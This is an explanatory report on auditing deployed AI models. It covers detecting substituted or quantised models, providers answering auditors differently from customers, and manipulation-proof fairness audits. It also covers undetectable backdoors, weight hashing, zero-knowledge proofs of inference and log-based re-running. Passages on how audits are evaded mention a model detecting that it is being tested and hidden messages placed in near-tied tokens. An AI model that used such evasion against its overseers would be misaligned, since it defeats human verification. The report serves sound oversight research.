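Two honest companies that download identical weights will produce different distributions of answers. Computers round after each calculation, so the order of the calculations affects the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 and then adding another 0.4 gives 100, because each sum is rounded down. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. In a language model, such differences can decide which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first, and every later token depends on that choice.

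The rounding can change with the chip, the numerical precision and the other requests a server is processing at the same time, and customers usually can't control any of these. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tests models under 12 run-time configurations and points out that evaluators often overlook these hardware factors. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), which surveyed 200 inference engines (the software that runs a model), identifies the engine as another undocumented source of variation in test results.

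Providers also set the temperature, penalties for repeating words, and default system prompts, and many of these choices are legitimate. An auditor who treats every difference as substitution will accuse honest companies. When Zhang and colleagues used IRIS to compare providers serving the same open-weight model, it found differences in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute these to real differences in precision and software, so IRIS correctly detected that the endpoints differed, but the results were not evidence that any provider had swapped the model.

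The auditor therefore has to decide in advance which variations to allow. Gao and colleagues accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. Mei and colleagues allowed 16 to 19 configurations and set the threshold high enough to cover all of them. Their false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary endpoints, which they had classified as honest from documentation and a short check. When they left repetition penalties and similar settings out of the allowed configurations, the test flagged an endpoint run by the model's own developer in 26.9% of audits of short answers.

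A longer list of allowed variations makes it easier for a dishonest provider to hide a change. If the scores in API-TAIL followed a normal curve exactly, a batch of 200 answers from an honest provider would contain, on average, fewer than one with a score above 3. Mei and colleagues had to tolerate between five and eight such answers per batch to cover the allowed configurations.

Collecting more answers doesn't solve this, because a larger sample makes the test more sensitive to honest differences in settings as well as to cheating. In the earlier example, 22,600 queries were enough to distinguish a 10.5% rate of 37s from a 10% rate. With that many queries, the test would flag an honest provider whose settings raise the rate to 10.5% 80% of the time, as often as it would flag one that cheats on 1% of requests.

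A long conversation can also shift a model's answers. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, asked an open Gemma model for a random digit. Its answer was 3 in 94% of cases in a new conversation, but 7 in 77% of cases after a long one. Tian also tested nine genuine models by comparing their answers in long conversations with reference answers from new conversations. The maximum mean discrepancy test wrongly rejected each model in 55% to 100% of repetitions.

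### What a detected difference means

Flagging an endpoint does not establish the cause of the deviation. Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms, and six of the seven sold Claude models. The concentration on expensive models fits the theory that resellers were cutting costs, and the cheaper price tiers on the same platforms deviated more on average. But a hidden instruction or a technical fault could also change the answers, and Fang and colleagues say that determining the cause would take independent evidence.

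Flags also become less trustworthy when cheating is rare. Suppose providers are cheating on 50 of 1,000 endpoints, and a test flags 80% of those 50 and 5% of the rest. It will flag about 40 endpoints correctly and about 48 wrongly, so more than half of the flags will be false. A customer who runs the same test every hour on an unchanged endpoint can expect about 440 false alarms a year. Repeating the test on flagged endpoints with new prompts removes many false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by legitimate differences in settings.

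The size of a difference also does not show whether it matters. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between their distance measure and the difference in accuracy on programming problems (R² = 0.392). API-TAIL usually flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt, yet passed endpoints with 4-bit weights when the answers were short. The 4-bit weights could easily be the greater concern for someone relying on a safety audit. They would have to repeat the relevant safety tests to find out whether a change affects safety.

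Passing these tests is weak evidence that nothing dangerous has changed. The sample-size formula assumes that substitution is equally likely on every request, but a provider can make substitutions only on certain topics. Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 applied only to requests about developing frontier models, so no number of questions about random digits would have revealed them. The test prompts have to cover the behaviour the auditor cares about, and she may not know in advance what that is.

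### Closed models and their own past

Customers who suspect a developer of secretly changing a closed model can at best compare its endpoint's answers with earlier ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities fluctuated even when nothing had changed, so the researchers compared averages. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for a test based on maximum mean discrepancy.

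Researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a model marketplace, returned any probabilities. Anthropic's own service returned none as of March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues.

A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text of a model's replies. It looks for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply. The software divides each token's score by a setting called temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. If the two scores are equal, each token appears half the time. If a tiny change to the model raises one score by 0.01, that token's share rises from 50% to only 50.25% at a temperature of 1, but to more than 99.99% at a temperature of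 0.001. A customer would notice the larger shift within a few queries.

Such prompts are easy to find. The researchers sent random inputs three times each and kept those that produced different replies. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services they tested. They tried the method on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as other text-only methods of similar accuracy, but it is sensitive to changes in hardware and software as well as in the model.

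Comparing an endpoint's current answers with saved ones can show only whether the model has changed since the first answers were saved. If the developer altered the model between the audit and a customer's first saved answer, the altered version becomes the baseline. An auditor could save a baseline during the audit and publish it, which would help if she knew that the developer had given her the same model as its customers. However, publishing the baseline would let the developer recognise its prompts.

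Checking a reseller of a closed model is easier, because the auditor can query the developer's endpoint at the same time. Tian designed such a test, LINEUP, for resellers that switch to a cheaper model partway through a conversation. Later turns cost more because the customer's software resends the whole conversation each time, so switching after four of eight turns would cut the bill by 52% to 61%. The switch is also hard to detect, because the substitute picks up the style of the earlier replies. When DeepSeek replaced Claude Sonnet, a text classifier's detection rate fell from 97% to 72%.

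In LINEUP, the auditor sends the conversation so far to the official endpoint four times, then ranks the reseller's reply among the four official ones by how closely it resembles the claimed model's writing. An honest reseller's reply is equally likely to land in any of the five places, so by chance it will come last in one turn out of five, and in four consecutive turns in about one conversation in 600. On two closed models, LINEUP detected 81% of substitutions after four turns and raised false alarms in 5.6% of conversations with an honest reseller.

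The official answers must be recent. In an earlier trial, Tian used official answers that were two to four days old, and the test wrongly flagged 3 of 24 honest conversations. Collecting the official answers at the same time as the reseller's replies brought false alarms back to about the intended rate. But the test then cannot detect a change that the developer makes for everyone, because the official answers change too.

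## What does an audit prove if the developer can answer auditors differently?

An audit made up of questions proves how a model answered those questions. It shows how the model will treat customers only if the company gives them the same model it gives auditors. If the company might not, extra questions help less than one would expect. With very flexible models, carefully chosen questions help no more than random ones. An auditor gains more from evidence that the company didn't supply, such as records of decisions its customers actually received.

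Most of the formal work covers yes-or-no decisions, such as loan approvals, and measures fairness only by the gap between two groups' approval rates. Its reasoning, but not its numerical results, also applies to chatbots.

### What 100 answers leave open

An auditor can't tell two models apart from their answers if both answer all her questions the same way, however much they differ on other questions. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan profiles, 500 from each of two groups, and an auditor submits 50 from each group. The model approves 30 from each, a rate of 60%, so the measured gap is zero.

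If she picked the profiles at random and the same model decides all 1,000, ordinary statistics apply, and the true gap is probably less than 20 percentage points. Otherwise, the bank could approve anywhere from 0% to 100% of the other 900. If it approved all the remaining profiles in group A and none in group B, the approval rates would be 96% for group A (480 out of 500) and 6% for group B (30 out of 500). It could also do the reverse, so the true gap could be up to 90 points in either direction, compared with 100 before the audit. Checking a tenth of the profiles has therefore narrowed the range by only a tenth.

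A real bank is unlikely to be at either extreme, because its customers would notice. The range includes every value the answers don't rule out, however improbable. To narrow it, the auditor needs other information, such as what kind of model the bank uses or what it told real applicants.

An audit result that shows a problem is more trustworthy than one that shows none. A bank has no motive to invent discrimination, so a large gap between groups is credible even if the bank knew it was dealing with an auditor. A clean result is credible only to the extent that the bank couldn't have treated the auditor differently, or had no reason to.

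What researchers examine has sometimes differed from what users get, and not always on purpose. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarisation, and that errors in data Meta shared with academics undermined published work. It also cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta cleaned up the results of searches Japanese regulators were running in its public library of adverts, instead of screening out scam adverts in general.

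### Knowing what kind of model it is

A company could also pass an audit honestly and then switch to a less fair model. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, asked when an audit's result would still hold after such a switch. They assumed the auditor knows the make-up of the population and the hypothesis class, which is the set of all models the company might use. They also assumed the company will keep giving the same answers to questions she has already asked, since she could ask them again.

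The models in the class that fit all the answers so far form the version space. An audit is manipulation-proof to within a margin ε if, for every model h in the version space,

|μ(h) − estimate| ≤ ε

where μ(h) is the model's true gap between the groups. In the loan example, if the auditor knows nothing about the model, the version space contains every possible way of deciding the other 900 profiles. The smallest margin she can guarantee is 0.9, or 90 percentage points.

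Knowing the class can greatly reduce the number of questions an auditor needs to ask. Suppose she knows that the bank approves everyone above a certain income and nobody else, but doesn't know the cut-off. If all the incomes differ, she can ask about the profile with the middle income, then about the middle of whichever half must contain the cut-off, and so on. Ten questions are enough to locate the cut-off among 1,000 profiles, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. She then knows all 1,000 decisions, and the bank can't change any of them by moving the cut-off without contradicting one of its ten answers.

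Yan and Zhang describe a procedure that chooses questions similarly for any finite class of models. They prove that no other procedure without randomness can guarantee the same accuracy with fewer questions in the worst case. Computing the best questions is intractable, so they also offer a practical approximation that repeatedly trains models like the company's.

The advantage disappears when the company's model is flexible enough. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, considered a class that can produce any pattern of decisions at all. One answer then reveals nothing about any other, so it doesn't matter which questions the auditor picks, only how many she asks in each group. They prove that the range of possible gaps has a width of

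2 − (share of group A audited + share of group B audited)

With a tenth of each group audited, the width is 1.8, which matches the range from −0.9 to 0.9 in the loan example. No method of choosing questions can do better than random sampling in this case. The same is true if the auditor doesn't know the class, because she has to allow for every pattern. Godinot and colleagues extend the conclusion to models that can fit any answers on the audited sample and still be accurate elsewhere, as many large modern models can.

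They also tested four kinds of model on three datasets, auditing 10% of each. They measured flexibility by how well each kind of model could fit randomly assigned labels. The more flexible the model, the wider the range of gaps that remained possible after the audit. With income data on 22,268 people, the gap could change little for simple linear models, while nearly the whole range remained possible for the most flexible ones. With data on only 395 students, even simple models could fit so many patterns that they became hard to audit.

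These experiments did not include language models. But language models are far more flexible than any model tested, so knowing a chatbot's architecture probably won't help an auditor much. Godinot and colleagues hoped their results would persuade regulators that auditors need more than black-box access.

Holding a company to its audited answers can also block legitimate changes. In the income example, the ten answers fix the cut-off permanently, even if the bank later has a good reason to move it. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, argue that Yan and Zhang's condition rules out almost any meaningful update. In their alternative, the company declares what kind of model it plans to adopt, and the auditor looks for models of that kind with the same gap as the current one. The number of decisions she has to see grows with the number of ways the new kind of model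 could treat the groups differently. If that measure of complexity is infinite, no number of decisions is enough. This method helps only with updates that the company announces.

Falsified answers during the audit are harder to handle. In a later paper, *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026), the auditor submits one profile from each group and sees only how the decisions compare, which also makes the model harder to copy. The method's guarantees hold if the chance of the company corrupting any given comparison is below one half. A company that always answered auditors from a separate model could easily exceed that limit.

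### Checking answers against independent evidence

An auditor can catch false answers if she already knows roughly what the true ones should be. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who checks whether a company's answers are both fair and plausible. Her prior is the set of models she considers plausible given what she knows about the task.

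The plausibility check provably gives no protection if the company knows the auditor's prior and at least one plausible model is also fair. If the auditor relies on a well-known public dataset, the company knows her prior, so she needs evidence that she has collected independently and kept private.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues then analysed an auditor who has a private set of cases with correct answers. She accepts the company's answers as plausible if their error on these cases is below a threshold τ. The distance between her correct answers and the nearest perfectly fair set of answers is δ. Her chance of detecting false answers depends on the number of questions and on the ratio δ/τ. It is zero if δ is zero, and it reaches 100% if δ equals τ. A company that alters its answers to look fair has to change the correct ones only where they are unequal between the groups. Their theorem assumes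 that an honest company always passes the plausibility check and that all plausible models are equally likely.

In practice, the threshold has to allow for some error because models make mistakes even when the developer answers honestly, and false answers can fall within the same tolerance. In experiments with US census data and photographs of celebrities, 10 to 20 percentage points of unfairness could go undetected. Increasing the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases eliminated this undetected unfairness for an easy task, recognising smiles, but not for harder ones such as predicting whether someone has a job. Auditing loan decisions would present a further difficulty, because the correct answer is whether the applicant would have repaid, and nobody finds that out about the people the bank refused.

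Records of the company's past decisions avoid this difficulty, because the auditor only needs to know what a customer was told, not which decision was right. Godinot and colleagues (2026) include check questions whose answers the auditor has obtained elsewhere. These work like random rechecks of a company's results, provided the company can't recognise them. If 5% of the answers are false, 30 checks have a 79% chance of exposing at least one, since 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79. But a few false answers can change the result of a small audit. With 200 profiles from each group, two false answers can shift the measured gap by one percentage point. Because they make up only 0.5% of all answers, 30 checks have just a 14% chance of exposing at least one.

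Godinot and colleagues therefore propose that the company answer a much larger set of questions. The auditor reads a random sample of the answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that prevents the company from learning which ones were read. A company that wanted to pass would have to falsify answers throughout the larger set, which makes a check question more likely to expose it. In a simulation with data on criminal defendants, the chance of detecting a concealed racial gap with 50 checks rose from 68% to 90%. With social media posts, where the smaller group made up 8% of the data and the gap was tiny, the chance rose from 1.5% to 2.8%. The method requires the larger set to resemble the cases the company handles in practice.

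Safety measures, like fairness measures, can look better without the underlying behaviour improving. For the safety figures that online platforms publish, *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) proposes treating different versions of the same content as equivalent and scoring them all by the worst version. A platform then has to reduce the harmful content itself to improve its figure, because replacing one version with another doesn't help.

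### Asking as a customer would

Elaborate checks are less necessary if the company doesn't know that an auditor is asking. According to Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, current regulatory practice requires auditors to notify companies in advance. Even without notice, the company must not be able to recognise the questions as an auditor's. Sending them over time reveals less than submitting them all at once, and lets the auditor choose each question based on earlier answers.

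A provider can recognize auditors even if they don't give their names. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026), which concerns systems for managing AI agents, recommends that auditors match ordinary users in every way the provider can observe, including by using the same software and public interfaces, having no special credentials, and connecting through ordinary networks. The paper also suggests that users run checks at random times and coordinate with one another.

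The advice to test anonymously conflicts with deeper access, because an auditor has to identify herself to receive raw reasoning, activations or a version without filters. She therefore needs open tests with deep access to find out what the model can do, and anonymous tests to check that the results apply to the product customers use. Anonymity also doesn't prevent the model itself from detecting that it is being tested.

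Customers can also donate records of decisions they received or conversations they had, which show what the product did when no auditor was involved. The auditor has to assume that the records are genuine and that the model hasn't changed since. To estimate a rate, and not just find contradictions, she also has to assume that the donors resemble other customers, which is doubtful if people with complaints are more likely to volunteer. With a chatbot, she would also have to compare many answers statistically, as in tests for substituted models.

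Finally, an auditor can send the same questions through the audit interface and the public product. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems from March to May 2026. All seven scored higher through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points over nine benchmarks. The largest difference was on a sycophancy test, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API than in the app. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored better than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API but worse in the app.

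Wang and colleagues could not reproduce the apps' behaviour by changing the settings available to outsiders. In the five systems they tried, adding publicly circulated versions of the system prompts reduced the average size of the difference only from 6.5 to 6.4 points, though those prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. The results don't show that any company intended the differences, or even that the apps ran different parameters, because the companies don't generally reveal which checkpoint answers a request.

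This makes deliberate differences hard to identify. If an auditor finds a three-point gap between the audit interface and the app, it is about the same as the average gap Wang and colleagues found, with no evidence of deception. She can still conclude that her results from one don't automatically apply to the other. Testing the app is also slower, and automating the tests may breach the company's terms of service. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours.

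### When the auditor has the weights

If the auditor in the loan example had the bank's weights, she could run all 1,000 profiles herself and measure the gap exactly, provided the bank really uses those weights. Internal access also helped in Goyal and colleagues' test with swapped answers, where an auditor who saw only decisions did no better than guessing. But a language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so an auditor looking for hidden behaviour has to inspect the weights as well as ask the model questions.

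*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect certain planted behaviours, even with the complete weights and training data. The proof covers particular kinds of simple model, not today's language models, and doesn't imply that any company has done this. But it means an auditor can't treat a clean inspection of the weights as proof that nothing is hidden there.

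Auditors with white-box access therefore also need evidence about how the developer trained the model. The training data and code aren't enough, because training also uses random numbers, such as the parameters' starting values, and the auditor needs evidence that those really were random. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a developer could prove it had carried out an agreed training procedure correctly, using random numbers that the auditor supplied. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. Both sides must also agree on the procedure beforehand, which is much harder when the developer's expertise lies in designing it.

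## How can an audit be tied to the model that is served?

An auditor can take a fingerprint of the weight file she tests and later check whether the company's servers hold the same file. This takes very little computation and catches any change to the parameters, but it doesn't detect a new system prompt, new filters or a router that sends some requests elsewhere. To show that the audited model gave a particular answer, someone has to re-run the request on a trusted copy, or the company has to supply a cryptographic proof. By late 2026 researchers could produce such proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters, but at more than 70 times the cost of running it.

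### Hashing the weight file

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. Suppose a tiny model has three weights, 0.46, 0.94 and 0.20, stored as 46, 94 and 20. A toy hash could take the first weight, then for each later one multiply the running total by 31, add the weight, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97:

(46 × 31 + 94) mod 97 = 65

(65 × 31 + 20) mod 97 = 95

The hash is 95. If someone changes the second weight from 94 to 95, the two lines give 66 and 29, so the hash becomes 29.

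The toy hash has only 97 possible values, so a cheat could easily find another file that gives 95, for example by changing the third weight from 20 to 117. SHA-256, a standard hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If the auditor computes the SHA-256 hash of the file she tests and publishes it as what cryptographers call a commitment, the developer can't later pass off a different file as the audited one.

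Publishing the hash doesn't reveal a closed model's weights. But if a company were secretly selling a public model under its own name, anyone could hash the public file and notice the match. A developer can prevent this comparison by adding a secret random number to the file before hashing it and showing the number only to the auditor.

The developer later has to show that the served file has the same hash as the audited one. Repeating the published hash doesn't prove this, so the auditor could compute the hash herself on servers she picks at random, though this covers only those servers on that day. She could instead rely on attestation, a signed statement from a chip about what it is running.

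A hash can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. If a server rounds the three weights to steps of 0.25, the file becomes 50, 100 and 25, and the toy hash changes from 95 to 56. Saving the same numbers in another file format also changes the hash. If the conversion always gives the same result, the auditor can repeat it on the audited file and compare the hash of the output with the hash of the served file. A match would confirm where the rounded file came from, but she would still have to test whether it behaves the same way.

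A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the software and settings used with them. The hash would have matched throughout the three Claude bugs of 2025 and after the unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt. An auditor can also hash the system prompt, filters, server code and routing rules, but she still doesn't know which model answered a given request.

### The Huawei precedent

British inspectors had a similar problem with telephone networks. In 2010 the Chinese network equipment maker Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff examined the source code of its products used in Britain. Huawei paid for the centre, and from 2014 a board chaired by a senior British cybersecurity official oversaw it. The inspectors had far deeper access than most AI auditors have, but in 2018 and 2019 the board reported that it could give only limited assurance, partly because the centre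 had difficulty confirming that Huawei had built the deployed software from the code the inspectors had read.

To confirm that the deployed program matched the source code they had inspected, the inspectors had to build the program from that code themselves and get a file equivalent to the deployed one. Huawei's build process was too poorly controlled for them to do this reliably. The 2019 report did not blame the defects it described on interference by the Chinese state. Disorganised engineering can therefore prevent inspectors from tying their findings to the deployed product even if nobody is trying to deceive them.

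AI auditors have an advantage here because they usually test the weights directly and don't have to rebuild them from training data and code. They only need to trace the weight file from the test to the servers. The steps in between, such as rounding the weights or adapting them to a particular chip, correspond to Huawei's build process, so the developer needs to make them repeatable.

### Proving which model gave an answer

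A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information it depends on. Here, the statement is that the model with a given commitment gave a given reply to a given prompt, and the secret is the model's weights.

Repeating every calculation would take a checker as long as running the model. Proof systems save time by checking many calculations at once with random numbers. Suppose a layer has two units, with weights (1, 2) and (3, 1). For inputs of 2 and 3, the company says their outputs are 8 and 9. The checker picks two random multipliers, say 5 and 2, and combines the outputs:

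5 × 8 + 2 × 9 = 58

She then combines the weights in the same way and applies them to the inputs:

5 × (1, 2) + 2 × (3, 1) = (11, 12)

11 × 2 + 12 × 3 = 58

The totals match. If the company had claimed outputs of 8 and 10, the first total would have been 60. A company could pass this check with false outputs only if its errors happened to cancel out under multipliers it couldn't predict. In a real layer, one such check can cover thousands of units.

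In a full proof, the company commits to its weights and intermediate results before it learns the multipliers, so it can't adjust the weights or results afterwards. It also proves that the combined numbers fit the commitment, and the checker never needs the weights. Extra random numbers mask anything the combined values might otherwise reveal.

These proofs have improved quickly. The zkLLM system, published in 2024, handled models with up to 13 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve and reported tests on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick has about 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token, which reduces the computation required.

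*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that this commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 chip proves about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 to 21 seconds. Proving took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

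According to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens per request. Many chatbot conversations are much longer. By default, each proof covers only one token, the most likely next token. An optional setting covers every token in a stored reply but applies a looser standard.

Those details come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), written by the maker of the rival system it describes. Sable proves the whole reply, including the random choice of tokens and the point where the reply stops, so a provider can't cut an answer short without failing the check. Proving a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, took 92.5 seconds on one chip. That was 50 times as long as answering the request with Solberg's own software, and about 90 times as long as answering it with a faster standard program.

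However, Sable isn't zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a few weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all the weights, so a company couldn't use it for a closed model. The customer must also see the full input, including the system prompt, or the check fails. This would expose a secret change like the one to Grok's prompt, but would also rule out Sable for any company that keeps its normal prompt confidential.

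Both systems also convert the model to a version that uses only whole numbers, because a proof requires exact arithmetic, while ordinary software rounds as it goes and can give slightly different results on different machines. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B ranked the same token first as the 16-bit original in 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version differed from the original in 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. On two Qwen3 models, Sable's versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, but that doesn't guarantee similar refusals. If a company wants to serve a provable version, auditors should test that version and commit to its weights.

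Solberg warns that a verifier should never take the commitment from the server whose answers she is checking. Anyone can recompute it from the published weights if the model is open. For a closed model, the auditor would have to compute it from the file she tested or watch the developer compute it from that file.

### Proving a random sample

A company needs to prove only a sample of its answers. If it secretly uses another model for 1% of requests, an auditor who demands proofs of 300 randomly chosen answers that customers have already received has about a 95% chance of catching it, because the company can't produce a valid proof for a substituted answer. In the earlier example of a cheating reseller, detecting the same 1% from the answers alone took about 22,600 queries. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so 300 proofs would cost about $19, although proofs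 for a leading closed model could cost much more. The auditor should count a missing proof as a failure, since otherwise the company could decline to prove the substituted answers.

Random sampling works less well for rare changes. Anthropic expected its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 to affect about 0.03% of traffic, so an auditor would need about 10,000 random proofs for a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. But a customer who suspected her own answers were affected could ask for proofs of those answers.

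*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that saves computation by checking only sampled paths through the network. Committing to all the intermediate values takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking a proof takes about 12 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM needs 388 seconds to prove one run of the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2. However, the proof includes the weights along the path, and sampling could presumably miss a change confined to a small part of the network. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports a method that adds about 1% to the time a 13-billion-parameter model takes to answer.

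*AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, considers real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

### Re-running logged requests

An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can check an answer by running the request again, but the new answer often differs from the original even when the settings seem identical. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different outputs, although the software was set to pick the most likely token every time.

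Their method allows for small numerical differences but leaves the provider little room to cheat. The provider and the auditor share a seed, a number from which software generates a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. To pick a token, the software multiplies a random number by the temperature, adds the result to the token's logit, and chooses the token with the highest total:

total = logit + temperature × random number

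Suppose "yes" has a logit of 2.0 and "no" has 1.9, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives random numbers of 0.1 and 0.5. Adding these to the logits gives 2.1 and 2.4, so the software picks "no". An auditor would find either answer plausible without the seed, but with it she knows that an honest provider should have returned "no" and that "yes" falls short by 0.3. Rounding differences normally change the choice only when two totals are almost equal. The auditor averages the shortfalls over many tokens and compares the result with the range that honest set-ups produce.

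In tests of this method, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. It detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUROC above 0.999 from 300 tokens of output, whereas the black-box tests described earlier had trouble with quantised models. The method requires no extra computation from the provider. Checking an answer is also often three to five times faster than generating it, because the auditor already has the whole text and can process its tokens in parallel.

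The method was less sensitive to small changes when the provider and auditor used different chips. With one model, Karvonen and colleagues had trouble telling a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. An auditor of a closed model would also need access to its weights on the developer's premises or in an enclave. The provider shouldn't choose the seed alone, because it could try several and keep the answer it liked. Sable avoids this by including a number from the customer in the seed.

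Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that auditors needn't accept approximate matches at all. On NVIDIA chips, repeated runs gave identical results down to the last bit when the following stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the versions of all the software
- the numerical format and the code that handles it
- the way the model was split across chips
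- the number of requests processed together (the batch size)

Most of these rarely change while a service is running. The batch size changes constantly, but the provider can record it as one extra number per model run. The exception was some code for models with compressed weights, because that code adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also built a program that reproduces the results of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor, so the auditor may not need the same hardware as the provider. The program has reproduced a full run only for a small model with 4 billion parameters.

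Exact matching matters most when an auditor suspects deliberate cheating. If the check allows for rounding differences, a dishonest operator can sometimes choose between nearly tied tokens and could hide messages in those choices. An approximate match is probably enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether a company has swapped its model.

Both forms of re-running depend on complete logs. If a provider leaves out requests that it sent to another model, the auditor will find nothing wrong with the rest. The provider could publish a hash of each day's log, which would stop it from changing entries later, and customers could check that their own requests were in the log. Logs contain private conversations, so the provider would need customers' consent or a way to run the checks without exposing the text.

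### Version records and change logs

Cryptography does little to help an investigator if the company has deleted the old model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* illustrates this with an imaginary financial adviser that a firm builds on another company's model. Over several weeks, the adviser steers clients towards a fraudulent product and makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted document in the firm's database, malicious instructions in a prompt, or an update to the model.

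The firm has its prompts, logs and documents but not the weights, which the model's developer holds along with the training data. The regulator begins with little more than transcripts and a version name, then learns that the developer has already updated the model, so testing the new version can't establish what the old one did.

An investigator needs "model version attestation", the paper's term for a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model, settings, retrieved documents and software that produced it. A useful record of a request would therefore include the hashes of the weights and system prompt, the versions of the filters and server software, the router's decision, the seed, any documents or tools the model used, and the reply.

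Much of this evidence disappears quickly. The server may overwrite a model's activations before a request is finished, and the full text given to the model is usually lost unless the company logs it. Document databases change as people edit them. Weights and training data last longest, but the developer usually holds them, so the people first harmed can rarely examine them. The paper doesn't test its procedure on real investigations, but its list of evidence is a sensible guide to what companies should save.

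Companies can also take simpler steps. A fixed version name, such as one that includes a date, lets an auditor say which release she tested and lets a customer keep using it. But both must trust the company not to change the model under that name, and the name may cover only the weights. The company can also keep a public log of when it changes the prompt, filters or routing, with a hash of each new version where possible. If it publishes a hash of the log too, it can't rewrite old entries unnoticed.

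Storing old checkpoints costs little compared with training them. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on one hard drive. The developer also has to keep the matching server software and settings, or the old weights may not reproduce the old answers.

| Method | What it establishes | Who can check it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weight file | The inspected server holds the audited file | An auditor with access to the server, or anyone who trusts its attestation | Very little computing |
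| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | A committed model chose the next token, or a stored reply meets a looser standard | Anyone with the commitment, prompt and reply | 72 to 94 times normal chip use |
| Proof that reveals some weights (Sable) | A committed model produced the whole reply | Anyone with the full input, though only open models suit it | 41 to 50 times the normal running time, depending on the request |
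| Re-running with a shared seed | The reply fits the named model, apart from small numerical differences | An auditor with a trusted copy | No extra computing for the provider |
| Exact re-running | The reply matches the recorded model, software and hardware | An auditor with a trusted copy and detailed logs | One extra number logged each time the model runs, plus the re-run |
| Version names and change logs | What the company says it changed, and when | Anyone can read them, but few can verify them | Staff time |
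| Saved checkpoints and request logs | Which version was live during an incident, if the records are complete | Investigators with access | Storage and privacy protection |

### When a change should trigger a new audit

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that a finding expire automatically when an important condition is no longer met. They would combine periodic reviews of slow-moving matters, such as a company's safety culture, with reviews after major releases or serious incidents. They would use automated monitoring to detect faster changes, such as altered settings.

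The conditions under which an audit finding remains valid should depend on the finding. Suppose an auditor reports that a service refuses 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks. She could tie this result to the hashes of the weights, system prompt and cybersecurity filter, and to a maximum share of requests that the router may send to other models. New weights would require repeating the full test. After a small edit to the system prompt, repeating a sample of the questions might be enough. A change to the biology filter would not affect this finding but could invalidate another.

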